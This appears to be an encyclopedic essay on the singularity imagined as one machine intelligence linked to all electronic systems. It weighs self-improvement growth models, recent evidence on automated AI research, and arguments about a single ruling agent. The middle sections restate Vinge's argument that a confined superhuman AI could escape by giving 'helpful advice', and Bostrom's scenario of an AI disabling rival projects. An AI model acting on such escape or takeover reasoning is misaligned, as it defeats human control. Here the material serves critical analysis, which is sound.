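# The technological singularity as one machine intelligence linked to all electronic systems

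## What the idea claims and where it came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines exceed human intelligence and people can no longer predict or control events. Writers disagree about what would happen next. In one version, an artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself until it far surpasses humanity, links itself to most of the world's connected electronic systems, and takes charge of the machines people depend on. It eventually spreads through the universe as a single intelligence that includes nearly everything electronic.

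A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Today's AI systems run on models. A model is a very large set of numbers that a company tunes by training on text and other data, then loads onto computers in data centres. Each running copy of a model is called an instance, and thousands can run at once. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. For example, it might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

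### Five claims

The picture bundles together five claims:

1. AI systems come to do the research that makes their successors, or themselves, more capable, and this carries them far beyond human level (self-improvement).
2. Such a system gains access to most electronic systems, meaning that it can enter them (connection).
3. It can make those systems do what it wants, reliably and against resistance (control).
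4. One agent ends up in charge, rather than many (one agent).
5. That agent, or its machines, spreads across space (cosmic spread). The futurist Ray Kurzweil writes of a universe that "wakes up".

Any of these could be true while the rest were false. A system could improve itself a thousandfold while cut off from outside networks and used only to prove theorems. The programs that search engines use to read the web already connect to an enormous number of servers without controlling them. Control doesn't require exceptional intelligence either, since a gang with stolen passwords can lock a hospital's computers without being smarter than the people who work there.

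Machines could also control everything without one machine controlling it all. One AI might run the power grid and another the banks, for different owners with different aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an order with a single ruling agency a singleton, and that agency could in principle be a human government with ordinary computers. As for the last claim, a probe that builds copies of itself from asteroid rock wouldn't have to be a superintelligence, and rival builders could each launch their own.

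This matters for how likely the whole picture is. The chance that all five claims hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second *given* the first, and so on down the list:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Each factor is the probability of a claim given that the earlier ones are true. This matters because a system far more able than people would presumably find it easier to break into things, so claims two and three seem more likely to anyone who accepts claim one. Still, if each of the five factors were 70%, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, the product would be about 17%. Somebody who finds every claim plausible may therefore have no good reason to find the whole idea plausible.

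### Brown and Clarke: the wiring does it

Science fiction writers imagined the linked machine early. In *Answer* (Brown, 1954), a story barely a page long, a technician solders the last connection and throws a switch that joins the giant computers of 96 billion inhabited planets into one. A colleague asks the new machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. The technician leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

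Brown's story contains four of the five claims, though in a strange order, since people have already spread through space before the machine exists. Self-improvement is missing, because nobody in the story builds a smarter computer. Connecting the existing computers is enough to turn them into a god. Brown doesn't explain why, and he hardly needs to in a story that works like a joke.

Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein" set the idea on Earth. SF Encyclopedia's *Computers* places it in the January 1964 issue of *Playboy* and lists related stories, including Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", which imagined home computers joined in a kind of internet as early as 1946. In Clarke's story, the world's telephone network comes alive after satellites link it together, and a group of engineers discuss the odd events that have followed. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke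 Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff, in which the network acts like a newborn baby and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

Clarke's story includes connection, clumsy control and a single mind, but not self-improvement or the stars. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Tim Berners-Lee named the story as one source of his idea for the World Wide Web.

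### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of self-improvement came separately, from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) briefly argued that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

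Three years later, he wrote a version much closer to the full idea, in non-fiction. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins by arguing that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

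Good then says it would be economical for the machines to communicate so well that they acted as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, which are limited to speech. Once the links between the machines were close enough, whether to count one or many would be just "a matter of definition". The same is true today of a thousand instances of one model passing messages to each other. To decide whether they are one agent, it seems better to ask whether they pursue the same aims and act on the same decisions than to count the machines or the cables between them.

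Good wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves. He called this "a possible route to world government".

It's hard to tell how seriously Good meant the summit. In his story, the machines merge by agreement, and the merged machine is an oracle that advises people. The essay's robots, whose "brains" are probably housed in the main machines, take their orders from humans. Good's version therefore includes self-improvement, connection and a single agent, but no takeover. He also wrote in a footnote that past a certain number of neurons, a brain might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can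 be too large. He didn't put much weight on this doubt, but it is a serious worry for anyone who expects one mind to run everything.

The famous version of the argument is the later one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packs it into a few sentences, which come apart like this:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
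2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. If the machine beats everyone at every intellectual task, it beats them at designing machines. The move from step three to step four is weaker, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if every generation does improve on the last, the gains could shrink. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, the total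 gain never exceeds two units. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one come faster, or at least not much slower. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty.

The argument also has a gap at the beginning, because it assumes somebody already has an ultraintelligent machine. Good partly addressed this. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a human-level machine wouldn't be worth the money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure, though his argument depends on it quite heavily.

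He also answered an objection from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design its successor to avoid losing its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. He had made the same argument in 1962.

He was half joking when he estimated the ultraintelligent machine's value. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million Keyneses, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning it might be worth minus a million. The paper doesn't argue that the machine would spread through other people's computers or leave the planet, so it supports only the first of the five claims.

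### Vinge's routes

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its modern name and much of its mood. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, lists four ways intelligence greater than human might arrive. People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Computers and their users might become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge expected at least one of these to happen between 2005 and 2030.

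Unlike Brown's super-calculator, the network in the second route includes people. Vinge thought of the internet as a combined human and machine tool, with millions of human minds among its parts, and he classed it as "intelligence amplification", his term for making people smarter with machines. Of the projects he listed under that heading, he thought this one was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

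Vinge adopted Good's idea of machines designing better machines but rejected the idea that they would be docile. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also didn't believe that confining it would work. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to data outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some years of the prisoner's time, it should be possible to come up with "helpful advice" that also lets the prisoner escape.

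This argument for claim two is only suggestive. It assumes that thinking time makes up for missing information and that the masters act on the advice. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He thought real superhumanity would require a different kind of mind, not just a faster one, but he could say little about it. He also didn't assume it would be a single self. The minds he imagined could copy and merge parts of themselves and grow or shrink to suit the problem, which makes the number of agents in charge hard to state, let alone predict.

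His 2008 article in *The Singularity*, a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, expands the four routes to five: an AI Scenario (superhuman AI in computers), an IA Scenario (intelligence amplification through interfaces), a Biomedical Scenario (better brains), an Internet Scenario and a Digital Gaia Scenario. The last two replace the old network route. In the Internet Scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases works well enough to count as a superhuman being. In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of embedded microprocessors, the small chips inside everyday objects, counts as a superhuman being without the people.

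The name borrows from the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth's living things and their surroundings behave like one self-regulating organism. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) writes that the digital version would consist of networked sensors, logic and effectors (devices that act on the physical world, such as motors and valves) practically everywhere, some standing free and some embedded in human bodies and in everything people make. He said that if the idea resembled any religion, it would be animism, the belief that objects have spirits, and not the apocalypse that critics of the singularity usually bring up.

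Vinge thought people would experience the two network scenarios quite differently. The Internet Scenario might leave no clear evidence of a superhuman player, and people could keep arguing about whether it had happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny because "reality itself would wake up", with an intelligence beyond that of humans and very unlike it.

Digital Gaia comes nearer than anything else in these early sources to a mind that is the world's electronics. But Vinge didn't think it had to be the only mind. In the 2010 notes he describes the different paths as running at the same time and affecting one another. He had also come to prefer comparing the singularity to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He left the fourth claim open, saying that a major question was whether all the possible kinds of mind would come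 into being or whether "first-movers" would block them.

### Awakening and takeover

Two quite different stories run through all this, and it's easy to slide from one to the other.

In the first version, a network becomes a mind that nobody designed and that has no single location. Clarke's telephone system is the pure example, and Digital Gaia is the updated one. In the second, people build an AI in one place and it then takes over the network. Vinge had also written that version, in his 1981 novella "True Names". Salon (1999) describes its plot as a battle between computer users in online disguise and a malign AI for control of a world-spanning network.

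Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, has separate entries for AI research succeeding, for the internet itself attaining life and intelligence, and for fine-grained distributed systems. The best-known line in his 1993 essay is less clear about the distinction. If networking has spread far enough into embedded systems, he wrote, it may seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Just before that line, he describes researchers who were only tweaking some parameters and are shocked when their model comes to life. The cause is a laboratory experiment, and the waking of the artifacts is how it might look to everybody else.

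Gizmodo's 2008 article *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces a passage on "hard takeoff", a transition that takes hours. Vinge expected it to come from deliberate research, when one group's experiment finally works. He thought it could happen that fast partly because of the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003. A worm takes over machines by breaking into one after another, which does not involve a network waking up.

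The two stories differ in the order of events and in difficulty. If a network becomes intelligent, it is already connected to its devices. Control seems easier in this case because the devices are already parts of its body, though even that is doubtful, since people can't control their livers at will. An AI in a laboratory is intelligent first and must then gain access to each outside system separately. Each system has its own passwords, staff and perhaps an off switch, and the AI must also keep its access once it gets in.

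The case for awakening is weak. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a 2007 conference where he asked Peter Norvig, a senior scientist at Google, whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, probably the largest collection of computers on the planet. Norvig said it hadn't. His answer is limited evidence because it was informal, is nearly twenty years old and covers only one company's machines, and it isn't clear what anyone would have been looking for.

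The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi raise a more principled objection in the same issue. On their theory, consciousness depends on integrated information, which is roughly the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Having many parts isn't enough, because what matters is how they depend on one another. A sensor that distinguishes light from dark generates one bit of integrated information. A camera chip with a million such sensors generates none as a whole, because each sensor works independently. The human cerebellum is a powerful computer, but it has little integrated information for much the same reason, because it is built of small modules that hardly interact.

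If they are right, linking the computers of 96 billion planets would not guarantee a conscious mind. Their theory has many critics, though, and it concerns consciousness rather than ability. A network might manage the world's traffic and trade with superhuman skill and feel nothing, and the people subject to it would hardly care whether it felt anything. The camera example does undercut the assumption in Brown and Clarke that a mind appears once enough machines are connected.

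Companies built today's capable AI systems deliberately, which is the first of Vinge's routes. This makes the takeover story much more useful to examine than the other one, because researchers can test real systems against real networks.

Different evidence bears on each of the five claims. The evidence on self-improvement comes from growth models, which are used to calculate whether each gain in ability speeds up or slows down the next, and from the measurements fed into them. The evidence on connection and control comes from the record of real networks and their failures, controlled experiments with AI agents, and incidents in which agents have acted on systems outside the laboratory. The fourth claim, of a world with one agent in charge, rests mostly on strategic and philosophical argument because nobody has ever observed such a world. The claim about cosmic spread depends largely on the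 physics of energy, speed, distance and the expansion of space. Surveys cover several of the claims, but they measure opinion.

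## Growth models: can a machine improve itself far beyond people?

Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he never worked out how much better each design would be. If AI research keeps producing large enough gains, the machine's improvement becomes explosive, but if the gains keep shrinking, it may keep improving for a long time without an explosion. Economists already study how research turns into technology, and a simplified version of their models needs only two equations.

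### The growth equation

Let R be all the research effort anyone has ever put into AI software, added together. Let A be the capability of that software, in the sense of how much useful thinking it gets out of a fixed set of computers. Suppose that

A = R^r

The exponent r measures how much research improves the software. When total research effort doubles, A grows by a factor of 2^r. The software becomes twice as good if r is 1, about 1.74 times as good if r is 0.8, and about 2.3 times as good if r is 1.2.

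Now let AI do all the research. The human researchers go home, nobody buys more computers, and new research arrives at a speed equal to the capability of the software:

dR/dt = A = R^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which research accumulates. Better software does more research per day, and that research makes the software better still. Dividing both sides by R gives the proportional growth rate of R, which is R^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as R grows. If r equals 1, the rate stays constant, which is exponential growth, like compound interest. If r is above 1, the rate rises as R grows.

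Starting from R = 1 at time zero, the exact solution is R = e^t when r is 1, and for any other r it is

R = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

| Time t | R if r = 0.8 | R if r = 1 | R if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The doubling times explain the surprising last entry. With r = 1.2, R first doubles in about 0.65 units of time, and every later doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. Because the doubling times shrink this fast, infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 5 units. With r = 0.8, the first doubling takes 0.74 units, and each later one takes about 15% longer than the one before.

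Self-improvement can still produce very large gains when r is below 1. With r = 0.8, R passes a million at about t = 74 and never stops growing. Growth also changes less abruptly at the threshold than the table suggests. At t = 5, R is about 117 for r = 0.98 and about 194 for r = 1.02, so somebody living through the first few doublings would have a hard time telling whether r was above or below 1.

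The equation also doesn't specify the unit of time. The r = 1.2 case blows up in five months if the unit is a month, and in fifty years if it's a decade.

The infinite result comes from the model's assumptions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to the world's population and got an infinite number of people on 13 November 2026. Population growth started slowing decades before that date. The AI equation similarly assumes that r stays constant forever and that research can happen instantly. But a fixed set of chips can run only finitely many different programs, so one of them must be the best, and thinking faster doesn't make a week-long experiment instant. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore limit how far software can improve in their simulation, and treat the distance between today's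 software and the best possible as a separate unknown alongside r.

An r above 1 implies that growth accelerates until something in the real world changes r. This acceleration could be enormous even if it is temporary. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call it "self-sustaining acceleration" and keep "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case.

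### Estimating r

AI hasn't taken over AI research yet, so any estimate of r has to come from the years when people did the research. If A = R^r, the growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of R, so in principle r is easy to calculate by dividing A's growth rate by R's.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They asked what would happen once AI systems could handle the entire development cycle, from framing the research question to testing the new model. Their report and Davidson and Houlden's later one both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are closer to one measurement than to two independent ones.

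Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, made a fresh estimate in 2026. They started from a figure for algorithmic progress of threefold a year, which means that each year it takes a third as much computing to reach a given level of capability. For research effort, they looked at staff numbers at the leading companies, which had grown two to three times a year, and at the supply of chips, which had grown about 3.3 times a year. They rounded all this to threefold as well. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives

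r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This result falls exactly on the dividing line only because both inputs are rough estimates of about three. The economists list other figures for algorithmic progress that would change r considerably. One team found 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would make r about 0.4 or 0.8. An estimate of 3.5-fold for the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows the first stage, gives 1.1, and another estimate of tenfold gives 2.1. These figures don't all measure the same thing, so their range isn't a proper error bar. But some imply runaway growth and others a steady slowdown, and no outsider can currently say which are right.

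Research effort is also hard to measure. It should include the computing that companies use to run AI agents as researchers, but the economists found no public data on how much they use. They assumed the amount was still small. They also noted OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Does a better AI do more research?

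The two-equation model contains another assumption, which is that software twice as good does twice the research. Cunningham and colleagues replace it with two quantities to be measured, so their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is a product of three terms:

r × (extra research effort from extra capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. To measure capability, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Multiplying computing power by about 2.7 has historically added about 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the product passes 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by 1/6.5,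 or about 15%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The economists conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

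This is a reasonable first attempt, but its conclusion could easily change. The fourfold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and the economists think it's very likely too high. It also describes only people's work, which is one ingredient of research. For both reasons, the true figure may be well under 9% a point. On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If r were 2.1, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and even 9% would exceed it.

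Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In a research note (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### The brakes

A company with a million AI researchers would still have to ration its chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its products and the other 90% on experiments. How much the extra researchers would help depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If the two are substitutes, better AI researchers need fewer experiments, but if they are complements, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

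Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to answer the title question of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by comparing two production models with records of the mix of labour and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The findings were inconclusive, leaving open what may be the most important unknown after r. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run the experiment directly by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing, though they acknowledge that it would be expensive.

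Hardware could also limit self-improvement, because some algorithmic improvements may work only in very large models. The economists illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing unless T also rises. A shortage of data could limit progress in much the same way, although researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from better data.

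Ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that may pick the low apples quickly but be unable to reach the rest. METR tested something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed.

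METR then gave six models an already highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR calculated that a human would become better value at a budget between zero and $3,300, depending on the model. So the better agents were cost-effective for small improvements but not for large ones. Companies have since released stronger models, and the cost of the human work is a rough guess.

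Tasks that AI can't do also limit progress, in a different way. Suppose a piece of research has two steps that take an hour each, and AI makes the second one instantaneous. The whole job still takes an hour because of the first step, and a faster AI wouldn't shorten it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts," in which AI progress speeds up while agents work through the parts they're good at, then stalls on whatever is left.

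The skill usually named as the one left to people is research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Its models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. This is one company's test of its own product, but it is some evidence against assuming that research taste will always be left to people.

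If more capable AI earns more revenue, companies can buy more chips and data, which loosens several of these limits at once. The two-equation model leaves this out because it holds the number of computers fixed. Such reinvestment could sustain acceleration even if software research alone wouldn't, although factories and power lines take much longer to build than a new version of a program.

### Thorstad's objections

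In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these points into a general argument against the claim that self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass people. He thinks the claim is extraordinary, because hardly anything keeps accelerating for long, and that its defenders haven't given strong enough evidence for it. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits would slow the process, and that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the inputs to it. For example, computing power rose exponentially for decades, while programs for chess and weather forecasting improved at a roughly steady pace.

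He is right about the burden of proof if the claim is about infinity, or about many orders of magnitude. But a machine might not need an explosion to end up well ahead of people, so a defender could make a smaller claim. With r = 0.8 there is no acceleration, yet total research still grows 32-fold by t = 5.

The value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so that objection is weaker than it looks. If r = 1.2, each doubling of the software takes about 1.8 times as much cumulative research as the last. Growth still accelerates, because each doubling also makes the researchers twice as productive. Economists have found strongly diminishing returns in farming and chip making, where a better product doesn't make the inventors cleverer. That is good evidence about research done by people, but it's less clear how far it applies when the product does the inventing.

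Thorstad's comparison of inputs with intelligence raises the question of what scale to use. Chess programs show steady progress when scored by rating points, but exponential progress when measured by how much computing they need to beat a given opponent. The choice of scale doesn't matter for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their two capability terms change with the scale, but the product of the two stays the same because only the resulting amount of research matters. The choice does matter for the claim that a machine could get "far beyond people". An AI that is a million times more efficient at training its successors may be only modestly better at forecasting an election, and nobody has a scale for measuring how far beyond people that is.

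Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer. His critics can reply that a shortage of chips isn't permanent, or that AI researchers may learn to get more from each experiment. Both are possible, but no one has shown either.

### Time horizons

Much more data has become available since November 2026. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation problems, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

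AI models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A smooth exponential in the horizon doesn't show that r is 1. The horizon measures only the output of AI research, while r also depends on the inputs, and the numbers of people and chips have been growing too. If research effort triples every year for reasons other than better software, software improves exponentially whether r is 0.5 or 2, by 1.7-fold a year in the first case and ninefold in the second.

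Results from inside the companies are also less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. An agent that completes about half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of a few hours in that job, well short of 27 hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

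Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes figures like these as proof that forecasters have been badly misled. He notes that at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He has a point that messy work is harder than tests. But success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, which is hard to see as evidence of a slowdown.

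### The jump in pretraining loss

A second set of numbers comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of OpenAI models on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models.

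In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 of these models for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. If r were constant and research effort had grown smoothly, this bend would have no obvious cause, so it looks at first like the moment when AI began to improve itself.

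In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the speed-up mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only in smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a more specific explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and fixing the problem let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the rate of improvement after the fix isn't a guide to the underlying rate of research progress. Without OpenAI's spending and staffing figures for each model, outsiders can't distinguish this explanation from a rise in r.

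Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on this stage. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical losses, around 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A sevenfold change in how fast loss changes could therefore mean a much smaller change in what models can do, or conceivably a larger one.

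METR has also tried to measure acceleration directly, using Anthropic's internal data. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the difference. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own improvement. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in predicting what happens next.

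*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by another blogger, doubts the explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but this happened in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later. If each company sped up only once, Anthropic may have just adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the 2024 part of this argument, since progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The test of the two explanations is whether Anthropic speeds up again, because a new training method speeds up progress once, while a feedback loop with r above 1 should keep speeding it up.

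*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement like an epidemic, with a reproduction number for improvements. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, the speed of research alone is poor evidence of whether the number is above 1, because productive researchers can make research go fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

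### Can agents do the research?

Other tests concern the second equation, in which AI does the research. In the NanoGPT trial, the speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, The Decoder reports, but many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that this is the kind of test that matters, because most benchmarks stick to narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

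Neither test measures r. An agent that can't replace a researcher hasn't closed the loop, whether r is 0.5 or 2. The tests do suggest that the assumption dR/dt = A was still false for these models in 2026, at least for research that needs a new idea. But one speedrun and two research questions are a tiny sample, and at the current pace of progress, a failure in July may not be much of a guide to the following summer. The tests also leave out mixed teams, in which people supply the ideas and agents do nearly everything else. Such teams could speed up research a great deal even if AI never passes a test of working alone.

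On this evidence, the first of the five claims is plausible but unproven. AI already speeds up its own development, and no known limit clearly stops this process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable, which seems fair.

### From capability to control

Even if r is 1.2 and every brake fails, the equation describes growth only in A, the amount of useful thinking that software gets out of a fixed set of computers. Those computers stay in a company's buildings however large A becomes.

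Self-improvement might produce a system that is superhuman at training its successor but mediocre at other tasks, such as persuading people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving itself. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

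A self-improving machine would also depend on people for electricity and chips while it grew. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition helped stop at least 20 data centre projects in the United States. Better training algorithms would not have secured planning permission for them. Whether a fast-growing project would outpace its rivals depends more on strategy than on growth rates. Even a vastly superhuman AI would still have to gain access to a power station and then, as a separate step, gain control of it.

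## Strategic and philosophical arguments: one intelligence or many?

Fast growth in machine intelligence doesn't determine who ends up in charge. If several companies own self-improving machines, they might all far surpass humans while the machines stay roughly level with each other. The claim that one agent will dominate therefore needs a separate argument, mostly about how rivals behave.

### The case for a single winner

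In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency that rules a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom imagines that such a machine might enforce only a few background rules and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

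His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a second term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead in technology or other means large enough to allow world domination. The argument for a single machine ruler then goes like this:

1. One project's AI becomes able to improve itself, and its ability grows very fast.
2. Because growth is so fast, a small head start becomes a large gap before rivals can react.
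3. The gap amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI, or whoever controls it, uses the advantage to disable rival projects.
5. The result is a singleton, which can stop new rivals from appearing.

The book's argument for a large gap depends on how long the jump to superintelligence takes. Competing projects are usually months or years apart, so if the jump takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before the next project begins it. If it takes decades, several projects could go through it at the same time.

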